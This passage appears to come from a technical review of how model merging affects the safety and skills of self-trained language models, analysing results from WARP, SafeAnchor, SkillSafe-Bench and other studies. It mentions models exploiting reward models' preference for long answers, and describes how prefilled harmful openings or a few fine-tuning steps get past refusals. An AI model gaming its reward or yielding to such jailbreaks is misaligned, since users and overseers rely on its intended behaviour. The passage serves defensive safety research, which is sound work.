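Most merges recovered much of the accuracy that training had just removed. On MathQA, for instance, the third round of training left Qwen 1.5B at 12.8%, below chance, and merging brought it back to 53.4%. The merged Llama model stayed within two points of the original throughout.

Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that merging keeps these abilities is too generous for Qwen 1.5B. After three rounds, the merged model was still 13.0 points below the original on SVAMP, 9.4 below on ASDiv and 9.1 below on MathQA. The MathQA shortfalls after each merge were 5.2, 8.4 and 9.1 points, close to the proportions of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 expected with a fixed anchor. The MathQA match may be chance, because the SVAMP and ASDiv shortfalls peaked in the second round.

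They also warn that not every model can improve itself this way. A model that already reasons well may not learn enough from its own solutions to make up for what it forgets, so the merged model may be no better than the original. The models tested were small and fairly weak, so the gains may not carry over to stronger ones.

None of these tests measures safety. Refusing harmful requests resembles MathQA in one respect, because the model is trained on neither during self-training, so the MathQA recovery is encouraging. Testing the same checkpoints on a few hundred harmful requests would have taken little effort.

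### An explanation that doesn't fit the method

Yuan and colleagues explain the lost abilities by looking at which layers change. They measure a layer's importance for reasoning by summing the importance scores of its weights, using the same kind of score that Wei and colleagues used for safety. The early and late layers scored highest on MATH problems, but self-training changed the middle layers most. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, by contrast, which was trained on 700 billion tokens of real data, the early and late layers had changed most. Yuan and colleagues infer that the self-trained model was memorising its training data in the middle layers instead of learning to reason.

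When they explain why merging works, however, they say that the *reasoning-critical* layers change a lot during self-training, which is the reverse of what they measured. They also write that their method keeps those layers stable while allowing useful changes elsewhere, but the formula can't do this because it uses the same λ for every layer. If training changed the middle layers three times as much as the early ones, merging makes the difference smaller in absolute terms, but the middle layers have still changed three times as much.

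The mismatch doesn't seem specific to self-training either. Fine-tuning on 7,500 real MATH examples also changed the middle layers most, although it changed the early and late layers more than self-generated data did. The comparison with the 700-billion-token model therefore doesn't separate the effect of the data's source from the effect of its amount. The paper's other explanation, which is simpler and more convincing, is that merging limits how far the weights move, so the model overfits less and keeps more of what it knew.

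### Merged models that score below both parents

Yuan and colleagues also tried merging after distillation, in which a student model learns from the answers of a stronger teacher model, here Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. MAWPS is another set of arithmetic word problems, and SAT-Math comes from the SAT, an American university entrance test.

| Student and test | Original, % | Trained, % | Merged, % |
|---|---|---|---|
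| Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | 63.0 | 54.4 | 71.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 24.3 | 45.0 | 42.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SAT-Math | 75.0 | 75.0 | 87.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MAWPS | 90.0 | 72.8 | 24.5 |
| Llama2-7B, GSM8K | 3.6 | 49.2 | 38.8 |
| Llama2-7B, MATH | 3.6 | 10.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama2-7B, SAT-Math | 25.0 | 18.8 | 28.1 |
| Llama2-7B, MAWPS | 64.1 | 55.1 | 76.6 |

Merging often helped, though the SAT-Math results are weak evidence of this. All six scores are multiples of 1/32, which suggests the test had only 32 questions. If so, Qwen's rise from 75.0% to 87.5% represents just four more correct answers.

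The merged Qwen model's score of 24.5% on MAWPS is strange, because its parents scored 90.0% and 72.8%. It could be a misprint, perhaps for 94.5 or 74.5, since the accompanying discussion doesn't mention a collapse. But the original table has 90.0 in bold as the best score and 72.8 underlined as the runner-up, and at least one of those marks would be wrong if the true score were 94.5 or 74.5.

Other results make a real collapse plausible. In the three-round experiment, six of the 30 merged scores on the additional tests were lower than the scores of both the original model and the newly trained one. All six were on SVAMP and ASDiv, two from Qwen 1.5B in the second round and four from Qwen 0.5B. In Qwen 0.5B's first round on ASDiv, for example, the original model scored 8.7%, the trained model 51.4% and the merged model 3.7%.

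These failures may come more from the form of the answer than from arithmetic. Qwen 0.5B originally scored 37.9% on MathQA but only 8.7% on the much easier ASDiv, and a single round of training is unlikely to have taught it to add and subtract. More likely, it learned to state its answer in a form that the scoring program recognised, and merging undid that. A merged model that mixed its parents' answer formats could fail in the same way on MAWPS. Yuan and colleagues have published their code, so someone could settle the question by rerunning the merge and reading the merged model's replies.

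### WARP

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, merge in every round of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method aims for a high reward without moving the model's behaviour far from where it started. They measure that movement by KL divergence:

KL = average of log [ p(answer) / p₀(answer) ]

where p is the trained model's probability of giving an answer, p₀ is the starting model's, and the average is over answers that the trained model writes. If the starting model gives each of two answers half the time and the trained model gives them 90% and 10% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 ≈ 0.37 nats.

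WARP averages weights at three stages of each round:

1. **During training.** RLHF usually subtracts a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. WARP measures the divergence from a running average of the model's own weights instead. After each step, the average moves 1% of the way towards the current weights, so the penalty starts out strict and gradually loosens.
2. **Between training runs.** Two copies of the model train separately on the same prompts in different orders. WARP then combines their task vectors by spherical interpolation (SLERP).
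3. **Back towards the start.** The combined model is averaged with the weights from which the round began, usually at λ = 0.3. The result starts the next round.

The last stage is a merge with a moving anchor. The second stage is one of the few places where the choice of SLERP over plain averaging matters. Ramé and colleagues confirmed that the two methods perform much alike on whole models, but the task vectors of their separate runs were almost at right angles. The plain average of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 71% as long as either one, while SLERP keeps the full length. SLERP reached higher rewards than plain averaging, at a slightly higher KL divergence.

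The WARP experiments ran for five rounds on Gemma 7B, a language model from Google. Merging back towards the starting weights gave more reward at a given KL divergence than any checkpoint from the training runs, and the trade-off improved with each round, though by less each time. In direct comparisons with answers from the model Mixtral 8x7B, where positive scores favour Gemma, the gains stopped after the third round. The five rounds scored 0.13, 0.16, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.17, compared with 0.07 for a single training run with the running-average penalty.

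Some of that advantage may come from extra training, since three rounds with two runs each take 46,000 steps, compared with 9,000 for a standard single run. The second stage also matters a good deal. Merging back towards the start gained much less reward when there was only one run to merge, which is all an ordinary self-training loop has.

Ramé and colleagues also measured how reward and KL divergence change with λ. Reward rises quickly at first and then levels off, as in the favourable parabola. KL divergence grows almost in proportion to λ, whereas in the parabola it grows with λ². The parabola is an approximation for small changes, and these runs changed the model's behaviour a lot. If a self-trained model's safety loss also grew almost in proportion to λ, a half merge would undo about half of it, rather than the three quarters expected from the parabola.

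### What WARP says about anchors and drift

Ramé and colleagues compared interpolating towards the model at the start of the round with interpolating towards the original model, and found similar curves of reward against KL divergence. They chose the moving anchor, the model at the start of the round, because it let them keep λ constant while still progressing to regions of high KL divergence. The derivation predicts this progression, but it is a drawback for safety.

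The choice of λ showed the same tension. Starting the second round from λ = 0.5 gave better results than starting from 0.3 at high KL divergence, but worse results when the divergence was below 65. A developer can take small steps when planning many rounds, but may prefer larger ones when computing power is limited.

The WARP paper includes no tests with harmful requests and says that repeated use would need a safety assessment in every iteration. Reward models tend to favour long answers, and models trained with RLHF learn to exploit this. The third round of WARP produced longer answers than the first at the same KL divergence from the original model, which measures the total change in behaviour. Safety could drift in the same way, so refusals need testing even when KL divergence is kept low.

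### Interpolating, restarting or carrying on

A reward model only approximates what people want. *Over-optimisation* happens when the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly but people would not. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies whether repeated rounds of training fix this. In each round, the current language model writes answers, a judge compares them, and the researchers train a new reward model on the comparisons, then train the language model against it.

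The experiments ran for four rounds on a language model with 410 million weights. A reward model with 7 billion weights took the place of human judges, and its "gold" score served as the measure of true quality. The reward models used in training had 70 or 160 million weights. Most setups used eight random seeds, and one used four.

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways to start a new round, which correspond to three choices of λ with a moving anchor:

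| Start of the new round | λ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The original fine-tuned model | 0 | Most robust |
| A blend of the last round's first and final weights | Between 0 and 1 | Improved steadily, but did not catch up |
| The last round's final weights | 1 | Over-optimised again in round 2 and did not recover |

When training continued from the previous round's weights, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The same treatment of the comparison data worked well when the model restarted each round, which is good evidence that the starting weights caused the low scores.

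Interpolation was much better than continuing training without it. Its average improved, but it did not rescue the runs that had over-optimised most severely. Each round also began further from the original model than the last, so later rounds started at a high KL divergence. This is expected with a moving anchor, which never removes what remains of a bad round after merging. A fixed anchor would shrink that remainder at every merge and might have rescued more of the runs, but Wolf and colleagues didn't try one.

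Interpolation did considerably better with the larger reward models. The paper suggests that it might match or overtake restarting after more than four rounds. That seems possible, since restarting prevents the model from building on earlier training.

### How a loop can improve while its weights start over

A loop that discards the trained weights every round can still make progress because its data and reward model improve. After the first round, Wolf and colleagues had comparisons of answers from the original model. After the second, they also had comparisons of answers from a trained model, including answers that exploited the first reward model's mistakes. They got the best results by training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far, so that the restarted language model had a better reward model to learn from each time.

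A self-training loop could similarly keep every solution that passed the filter, go back to the aligned starting model, and train it on the enlarged collection. The final model would then be one training run away from the starting model, however many rounds produced the data. Merging the two would be a single merge of the kind that Farn and colleagues tested, so the evidence from one-off merges would apply more directly.

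Restarting stops damage from building up in the weights, but training on a large stock of accumulated answers may cause more damage at once. When Shao and colleagues fine-tuned the original coding model on all the correct solutions from an Absolute Zero run, its safe rate fell by 18 points, compared with 7 points in the reinforcement learning run that produced them.

### Checkpoint averaging in a published model

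Developers also average checkpoints while building models for release. In *JT-SAFE*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2025) describe how they did this while pre-training a model with 35 billion weights at China Mobile. They averaged checkpoints early in training to keep it stable, and later to improve performance. They tried several averaging methods and started each new stage from whichever model scored best.

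The finished model is quite safe, refusing or otherwise handling 95.7% of the StrongReject test correctly. However, this result doesn't show how averaging affects safety, because Feng and colleagues didn't compare versions with and without merged checkpoints. They only compared versions with and without their specially annotated training data, and before and after post-training. The averaging also took place before safety training, when the model had no trained refusals to protect. The result is therefore not enough to support a claim that companies already use merging to keep models safe.

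### Repeated repair with safety measured

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) come closer to the missing experiment in *SafeAnchor*. They trained safety-trained chat models on medical questions, then legal ones, then programming, and measured safety at the end. The training data came from existing datasets, not from the models themselves. One of the methods they compared was Safe LoRA, which repairs weights by projection instead of interpolation. They applied it after each stage.

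The safety score is the average of the refusal rate on HarmBench, truthfulness on TruthfulQA, and freedom from bias on BBQ. The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat were as follows.

| Method | Safety score | Average skill in the three fields |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary LoRA training | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Safe LoRA after every stage | 61.3 | 57.8 |
| 10% safety examples in the training data | 64.8 | 60.9 |
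| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Safe LoRA kept 80% of the gain in skill but recovered only 37% of the lost safety. The percentages were the same for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Djuhera and colleagues had found that Safe LoRA removed 62% of the added harm after a single round of training. The comparison is rough because the tests differ and two thirds of the SafeAnchor score doesn't measure refusals. Still, the results fit the concern that a repair that examines each round's change separately can miss what builds up over several rounds.

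SafeAnchor uses both a moving anchor and a fixed one. Before each stage, it uses 500 examples to estimate which directions in the weights matter most for safety, and it removes most of each update's movement along them. It also penalises KL divergence from the model at the end of the previous stage. This anchor moves, so it would allow a small loss of safety at every stage. The fixed anchor is a test of 200 harmful requests after each stage. If the refusal rate is more than 5% below the original model's, the model gets 200 steps of extra training that includes safety examples. Only three of 15 stages triggered this extra training.

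SafeAnchor worked much better than Safe LoRA, recovering 87% of the lost safety and keeping 95% of the skill. Both its internal test and the final evaluation use 200 requests from HarmBench, which would favour SafeAnchor if the two sets overlap. Its success doesn't show that interpolation would work, because SafeAnchor uses safety data throughout and never averages the weights.

Liu and colleagues penalize changes in safety features during self-training. Their penalty is also a fixed anchor, because it always compares the model with the aligned model that training started from. They prove that if the penalty term stays below ε, the average probability of refusal changes by at most C√ε for some constant C, however many steps the training takes. But if C is large, refusals could disappear altogether without violating this bound, so the guarantee is only useful once someone has estimated C.

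A fixed anchor can also be used to decide whether to accept each round. *ReSI* (2026) describes a loop that repeatedly attacks a model and retrains it to be safer. A new version replaces the old one only if it is safer, still follows instructions and doesn't refuse too many harmless requests. The limits on what it may lose are set relative to the initial model. The reference point matters for the same reason as in merging. If each round may lose two points compared with the previous round, the model can lose 20 points over ten rounds, whereas a two-point limit relative to the initial model caps the total loss at two.

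A developer could use such a rule to choose λ in a self-training loop. After each round, they would test merged models from λ = 0.9 downwards and keep the first whose refusal rate is within two points of the aligned start's. With a fixed anchor, the search could go back to the aligned start, so there would always be a safe model to fall back on, whereas with a moving anchor it could only go back to the model that began the round.

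## Conditions under which merging loses safety or skill

Some merged models are less safe or less capable than every model that went into them. Most of the clearest cases come from merging separately trained specialists, so the cause of each failure matters for judging whether it could also happen when an aligned starting model is merged with its self-trained checkpoint.

### An unsafe parent

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) merged well-aligned general models with specialists that had much weaker safety behaviour. They paired Mistral-7B-Instruct with MAmmoTH-2-7B, a science and mathematics model, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical model. They measured safety as the share of replies to 1,733 harmful prompts that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe.

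The mixing weights and other settings were chosen in three ways. A grid search tried many combinations and kept the one that was most accurate in the specialist's field. An evolutionary search looked for settings that reproduced the specialists' answers to questions in their own fields. A second evolutionary search also used harmful questions, with refusals as the right answers.

| Model | Mistral pair, safe % | Science accuracy, % | Llama pair, safe % | Biomedical accuracy, % |
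|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 91.5 | 49.6 | 97.9 | 68.9 |
| Specialist | 64.8 | 53.1 | 48.3 | 71.8 |
| SLERP, grid search | 75.1 | 53.7 | 82.3 | 74.1 |
| TIES, grid search | 72.7 | 53.7 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
| TIES, evolutionary search | 61.6 | 52.0 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| TIES, evolutionary search with safety data | 78.1 | 54.2 | 96.0 | 73.6 |

The paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", fits the Mistral pair better than the Llama pair. After the grid search, the Mistral merges scored 3 to 5 points lower on safety than the average of their parents, while the Llama merges scored 9 to 16 points higher.

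A merge can also be less safe than its worst parent. Hammoud and colleagues merged Mistral, MAmmoTH and the mathematics model WizardMath, which scored 91.6%, 65.0% and 80.0% for safety. The TIES merge from the first evolutionary search scored 49.1%, which is further evidence against the safety floor that Hu and colleagues proposed. It is weaker evidence about interpolation, because the mixing weights in a TIES merge need not add up to 1. But LM-Cocktail, which takes a true weighted average, also scored slightly below the worst parent, at 62.3%.

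The safety data for the repair is synthetic. An uncensored model writes harmful questions, the models in the merge answer them, and Llama Guard 2 picks out the refusals. The search then minimises

loss = safety loss + 0.3 × specialist loss

With 1,000 questions of each kind, this raised the Llama merge from 79.8% to 96.0% safe without reducing its biomedical accuracy. With 200 of each, it reached 95.6%. The Mistral pair never got above 78.3%, so better settings could not restore most of Mistral's own safety. Llama Guard 2 both selected the refusals and judged the results, which may favour the method a little.

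For an aligned start and its descendant, the same repair amounts to choosing λ with some harmful questions as well as task questions.

### Merging with a checkpoint that has already drifted

The repair proposed by Hammoud and colleagues requires at least one well-aligned parent, and a self-training loop with a moving anchor may not have one after a few rounds. Suppose again that every round moves the weights the same distance in the same direction. If the anchor has drifted three rounds from the aligned start and the new checkpoint four, merging them with λ = 0.5 gives a model 3.5 rounds away. Under the parabola approximation, its safety loss is 12.25 units, compared with 9 for the anchor and 16 for the new checkpoint. No λ between 0 and 1 can bring the loss below 9. Merging the same checkpoint with the aligned start at λ = 0.5 would give a model two rounds away, with a loss of 4.

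The synthetic safety data would omit refusals that all the merged models have lost, because the procedure discards any question that no model in the merge refuses. If an aligned starting model refuses 1,000 questions and the drifted models all comply with the same 300 of them, only 700 remain in the dataset. The search then protects only the refusals that survived. Collecting the refusals once, from the aligned starting model, avoids this problem.

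Hammoud and colleagues suggest that alignment could also deteriorate from round to round in federated learning, in which a server repeatedly averages models that different parties have trained. They did not test this. A fixed anchor prevents the gradual loss only if the starting model was well aligned.

### Updates of unequal size

Merging can also fail when both parents have useful safety behaviour. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model. One learned to rate the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, using about 9,000 examples from the CARES dataset. The other learned to refuse jailbreaks, using 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak. They merged the two models with equal weights.

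| Model | Harm ratings correct, % | Jailbreaks refused, % | Harmless prompts answered, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Trained to rate harm | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The merged models kept most of their refusals but lost nearly all their ability to rate harm. The two task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they did not oppose each other. But the refusal vector was four to five times longer than the harm-rating vector in every layer, and Choudhary and colleagues attribute the lost ability to this difference.

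When two weight updates are merged, the larger one can decide the model's behavior even if the updates are at right angles. Suppose a model has two weights, and it rates a harmful prompt if the first is larger and refuses if the second is larger. Starting from (0, 0), training on ratings adds (1, 0) and training on refusals adds (0, 4). The average of these updates is (0.5, 2), so the merged model refuses harmful prompts. It would rate them only if the refusal update's share of the merge were below 20%. If both updates had length 1, their average would be (0.5, 0.5), which favors neither behavior.

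TIES can make the imbalance worse because it keeps only the larger change wherever two updates disagree in sign. In Choudhary and colleagues' merge, it kept the refusal update's change in 73.5% of these conflicts.

Their explanation may be incomplete. The original Gemma got only 0.3% of the ratings right, while random guessing among four levels would get about 25%, so it presumably didn't give a rating at all. Halving the rating update may be enough to stop the model from answering with a rating, even without a conflicting update. Merging the rating model with the original Gemma at λ = 0.5 would test this, but Choudhary and colleagues do not report such a merge.

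Choudhary and colleagues trained a new refusal model on only 9,000 examples, which made large weight changes about 40 times rarer. If the size of the weight changes were the whole cause, the ratings should have recovered, but accuracy under plain averaging was 10.5%, slightly lower than before. Only DARE-TIES behaved as expected, with accuracy rising to 20.0% and jailbreak refusals falling to 29.2%, about the level of the original Gemma. They leave the more direct test, rescaling the two full-data updates to equal length, to future work.

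RESTA and SafeMERGE combine the self-training update with a separately trained safety update, so one could outweigh the other. If the safety update stays the same while the self-training update grows each round, a balance that worked in the first round could favour the new skill by the fifth. Scaling down the self-training update would restore the balance but would also reduce the new skill. Plain interpolation in a self-training loop avoids this problem because it has only one task vector.

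### Broken text

A merged model may also write repetitive or incoherent text, which researchers call text degeneration. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* (Qing, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) tested task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES on sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and found that merging can cause text to break down in places even when overall performance seems to improve.

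An average score can hide severe failures in a small share of replies. Suppose a model's replies average 7.0 out of 10 before merging. After merging, 980 out of 1,000 replies average 7.3, while the other 20 are loops of repeated words that score 1 each. The average rises to 7.17, although one reply in 50 is now useless.

Qing and colleagues studied both interpolation, which stays between the original models, and extrapolation, which goes past one of them. Extrapolation is probably riskier, since Hu and colleagues found that doubling the change from post-training ruined Gemma-3-12B's mathematical ability. Song and Zheng note a similar trade-off in removing bias by subtracting a task vector. Subtracting too much often makes the text less fluent, while subtracting cautiously may leave some of the bias.

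*Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) is more encouraging, reporting that going past the aligned weights improved the scores of twelve models on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. But both tests summarise the quality of many replies in one number, so occasional breakdowns may not show up in the scores.

Interpolation can also break a model if the parents are far apart. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, merged the mathematics and coding versions of Qwen2.5-7B and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 8.6 for the general Qwen model and about 460,000 for the plain average of the two specialists, which could no longer predict text.

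Milder damage may appear only when the model has to write. Lee and colleagues compared two versions of their merging method, and the worse one scored 19.2 points lower on GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution. On five multiple-choice tests, it scored only 1.4 points lower on average. A developer who checks a merge with multiple-choice questions could therefore miss most of the damage. Reading the worst replies and counting repeated phrases would work better.

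### Conflicting aims

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked whether merging can balance helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They used DPO to train separate copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 for different aims, then merged them. For comparison, they trained single models on mixtures of all the data. The strongest mixture used Hummer, a method that limits conflicts between preference datasets.

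In the table, honesty is the share of replies without fabricated claims, and safety is the share of safe replies to harmful requests. The last column for each model shows its score on OR-Bench, which tests for needless refusals and gives higher scores to better models.

| Version | Llama honesty | Llama safety | Llama OR-Bench | Mistral honesty | Mistral safety | Mistral OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
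| Original | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Honesty training | 54.7 | 92.2 | 22.0 | 65.2 | 84.0 | 60.8 |
| Harmlessness training | 53.3 | 92.4 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 85.4 | 69.5 |
| Mixed data, Hummer | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 62.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 |
| Plain average | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 | 60.6 | 81.5 | 72.9 |
| RESM | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 61.5 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

Yang and colleagues have limited evidence for their conclusion that honesty training and harmlessness training weaken each other. Honesty training made both Llama and Mistral safer on harmful requests, and their harmlessness scores fell only because those scores also include OR-Bench. Harmlessness training barely changed Llama's honesty and lowered Mistral's by about 3 points on a test of 500 prompts, which could be due to chance.

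They also conclude that merging resolves the conflict better than mixing data. Their merging method, RESM, splits each weight change into its main directions and reweights them. Their main measure averages the percentage gains in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. By that measure, RESM improved Llama by 15.0%, compared with 10.2% for Hummer. But more than three quarters of RESM's gain came from harmlessness, and all of that came from OR-Bench, while Llama's safety on harmful requests fell by 1.2 points.

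Plain averaging, the method closest to the one proposed for self-training, did worse than Hummer by the same measure. It improved Llama by 7.4% and left Mistral essentially unchanged, while Hummer improved Mistral by 1.5%. Plain averaging still beat a simpler data mixture on Llama, so it may be a reasonable choice when there is no time to design a good mixture.

One of Yang and colleagues' experiments is closer to a self-training loop. They trained each model in three successive stages with different preference data, then merged the checkpoints. All 13 merged versions of Mistral scored lower on honesty than the original (62.2). Eight also scored below the unmerged final checkpoint (57.4), although the plain average scored slightly above it (59.2). The changes on Llama were smaller. Merging successive checkpoints of one model therefore may not restore what training has weakened, especially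 if the merge gives little weight to the original.

### Failures that need unrelated specialists

Some merges fail because the specialists learned incompatible things. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged eight specialists at a time, each trained on a different language task. Plain averaging of eight Qwen2.5-7B specialists lowered accuracy only from 96.0% to 94.5% on SST-2, a test of recognizing positive film reviews. On WNLI, which tests the meaning of pronouns, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 19.7%. Statistical tests showed that the choice of tasks mattered much more than the merging method. Averaging eight models also shrinks each specialist's update to an eighth of its size, so dilution may explain part of the loss.

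Cao and colleagues found that conflict between the specialists' internal representations predicted these failures, while conflict between their weights hardly did. Lee and colleagues seem to disagree, because they predict collapse from the weights alone:

interference score = c × √(I / K)

where K is the number of specialists, I is the variance of their task vectors averaged over the weights, and c is the share of the average update that the merge applies. Of their 22 merges, seven were destructive, and the other 15 ended within a point of the base model or above it. Five of the destructive merges exceeded a threshold on the score and none of the harmless ones did. Lee and colleagues also predicted the outcomes of 14 merges before testing them, and 12 of the predictions were right.

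The two findings may be compatible. Cao and colleagues' weight measures are ratios and cosine similarities, which stay the same if every task vector doubles in length, whereas the interference score doubles. Lee and colleagues also found that disagreement in sign was a poor predictor, so the absolute size of the disagreement may be what matters.

PRISM repairs the merge by removing all but the largest parts of the averaged update. It kept the merge of the mathematics and coding models at 67.8% on six tests, compared with 68.0% for the general Qwen model and 49.5% for the plain method. But PRISM's update is only 2.2% as long as the average, and shrinking the whole average to that length gave 68.1%. PRISM did somewhat better on programming, but it scored 30.2% on a hard mathematics test where the mathematics specialist scored 53.6%. The repair avoids collapse largely by staying close to the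 base model, so it loses much of the skill that motivated the merge.

### Failures between a model and its own descendant

With only one task vector, there is no variance between specialists, so the interference score is zero however far training has moved the weights. Conflict between specialists can't cause a failure in this case, but a developer can't use the score to detect other causes.

In one of their wrong predictions, Lee and colleagues merged Qwen2.5-7B-Coder with its own instruction-tuned version, measuring both task vectors from the general Qwen model. The two models had moved in nearly the same direction, so the score was low, but average accuracy fell to 39.3%, compared with 68.1% for the general model. With c = 0.5, the merge had moved both coding models halfway back to the general model, a distant ancestor. Wang had found a large barrier between a smaller Qwen coding model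 and its general base, and there was probably one here too. Lee and colleagues also merged only the feed-forward layers by default and left attention at the general model's values, which could have added to the damage.

By contrast, merging the chat model Tulu-3 with its own DPO-trained version caused no harm. The merged model scored 64.5%, compared with 59.3% for their shared Llama base. A short self-training run is probably closer to this case than to the coding models.

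The risk of merging grows with the amount of training. Lee and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one on Japanese text and the other on biomedical abstracts. Merging them was harmless after each had trained on a billion tokens. After up to a billion more tokens at five times the learning rate, the merged model scored 20 points below the base model. This result comes from merging two specialists, but a long self-training loop could also move a single model so far from its aligned starting point that interpolating between the two is no longer safe.

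A loop with only one task vector can still fail because its anchor is unsafe, because its weights have moved too far, or because no λ keeps the skill without the damage. Interpolation also failed to repair the most over-optimised policies in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, which involved no unrelated specialists. Of these problems, excessive distance is the easiest to detect without safety data. A developer can measure the loss on ordinary text at several values of λ. If the loss rises between the two ends, that is a reason to merge from an earlier checkpoint.

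## What the safety tests can and cannot show

Most merging experiments measure safety by giving a model each harmful request once, in plain wording, and counting the harmful replies. A merged model can do well on such a test and still be easy to jailbreak, or behave badly in ways unrelated to refusal.

### Shallow alignment

Refusals depend heavily on how a reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI. They then started the pretrained Llama-2's replies with the first few words of a refusal. With the most effective opening, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and for the pretrained Gemma-7B it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

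Even a pretrained model has learned how refusals usually continue, so safety training can get most of its effect by changing only the first few tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time). Qi and colleagues call this *shallow safety alignment*. They compared aligned models with their pretrained bases on harmful answers and found that the models' predictions differed much more, as measured by KL divergence, at the first few tokens than at later ones. Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model more than this, because people rarely write examples that start to help and then refuse, and a model that always refuses at once is never penalised for what it would have written after starting to help. When given the start of a harmful reply, the aligned models went on to give a harmful answer more than half the time.

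A simple test can miss this weakness. Suppose two merged models each open with a refusal 98% of the time. When they don't, the first always gives a harmful answer, while the second breaks off before giving one half the time. On 400 requests, the first would give about eight harmful replies and the second about four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But if an attacker could reliably prevent the opening refusal, the first model would comply every time and the second only half the time.

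Fine-tuning changes the first few tokens of a model's response most. Six updates on harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. A merge could therefore plausibly restore refusals with a small change to the weights. But the model would then appear fully recovered on an ordinary safety test, even if the merge had restored only the opening of its responses.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current alignment as shallow, but *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity shows more clearly that an answer is harmful as the answer gets longer, even though the model keeps writing it. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning leaves a model's ability to recognize harmful requests largely intact.

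### SkillSafe-Bench on fixed prompts

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, built SkillSafe-Bench to test merged models with both fixed prompts and attacks. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They merged each with a version they had fine-tuned on mathematics, and separately with a public "uncensored" version that had its refusals removed. Using four merging methods and five mixing weights, they produced 120 merged models. They counted a reply to one of 400 HarmBench requests as harmful only if both automatic judges, HarmBench's own classifier and Llama Guard 3, flagged it.

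Every merge combines an aligned starting model with a single descendant, so the grid also tests points along the line through the two models' weights, which is the line that matters for self-training. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, for plain task arithmetic.

| Aligned start | Merged with | λ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Mathematics | 19.5 | 17.5 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.7 |
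| Llama | Mathematics | 17.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Mistral | Mathematics | 48.3 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen | Uncensored | 19.5 | 26.8 | 32.5 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama | Uncensored | 17.0 | 18.2 | 24.7 | 30.7 | 38.0 | 53.0 |
| Mistral | Uncensored | 48.3 | 50.7 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 62.7 | 65.2 |

The four methods differed by at most 3.5 points, which is what one would expect when there is only one task vector.

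Merging reversed little of the rise in Mistral's ASR from mathematics training. Training raised the ASR by 16.9 points, and 99% of that rise remained at λ = 0.6, compared with the 36% that the favourable parabola predicts. Even at λ = 0.4, 81% remained. Mistral complied with almost half the requests before any mathematics training, so it was probably close to the boundary between refusing and complying on many of them, and a small change in the weights would have been enough to change its response.

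Llama's uncensored results fit the parabola much better. The merges at λ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 had 3%, 21%, 38% and 58% of the full rise, compared with the parabola's 4%, 16%, 36% and 64%. The shape of the safety curve therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the training. None of the six rows has a dramatic jump, since the largest change between neighbouring values is 15 points.

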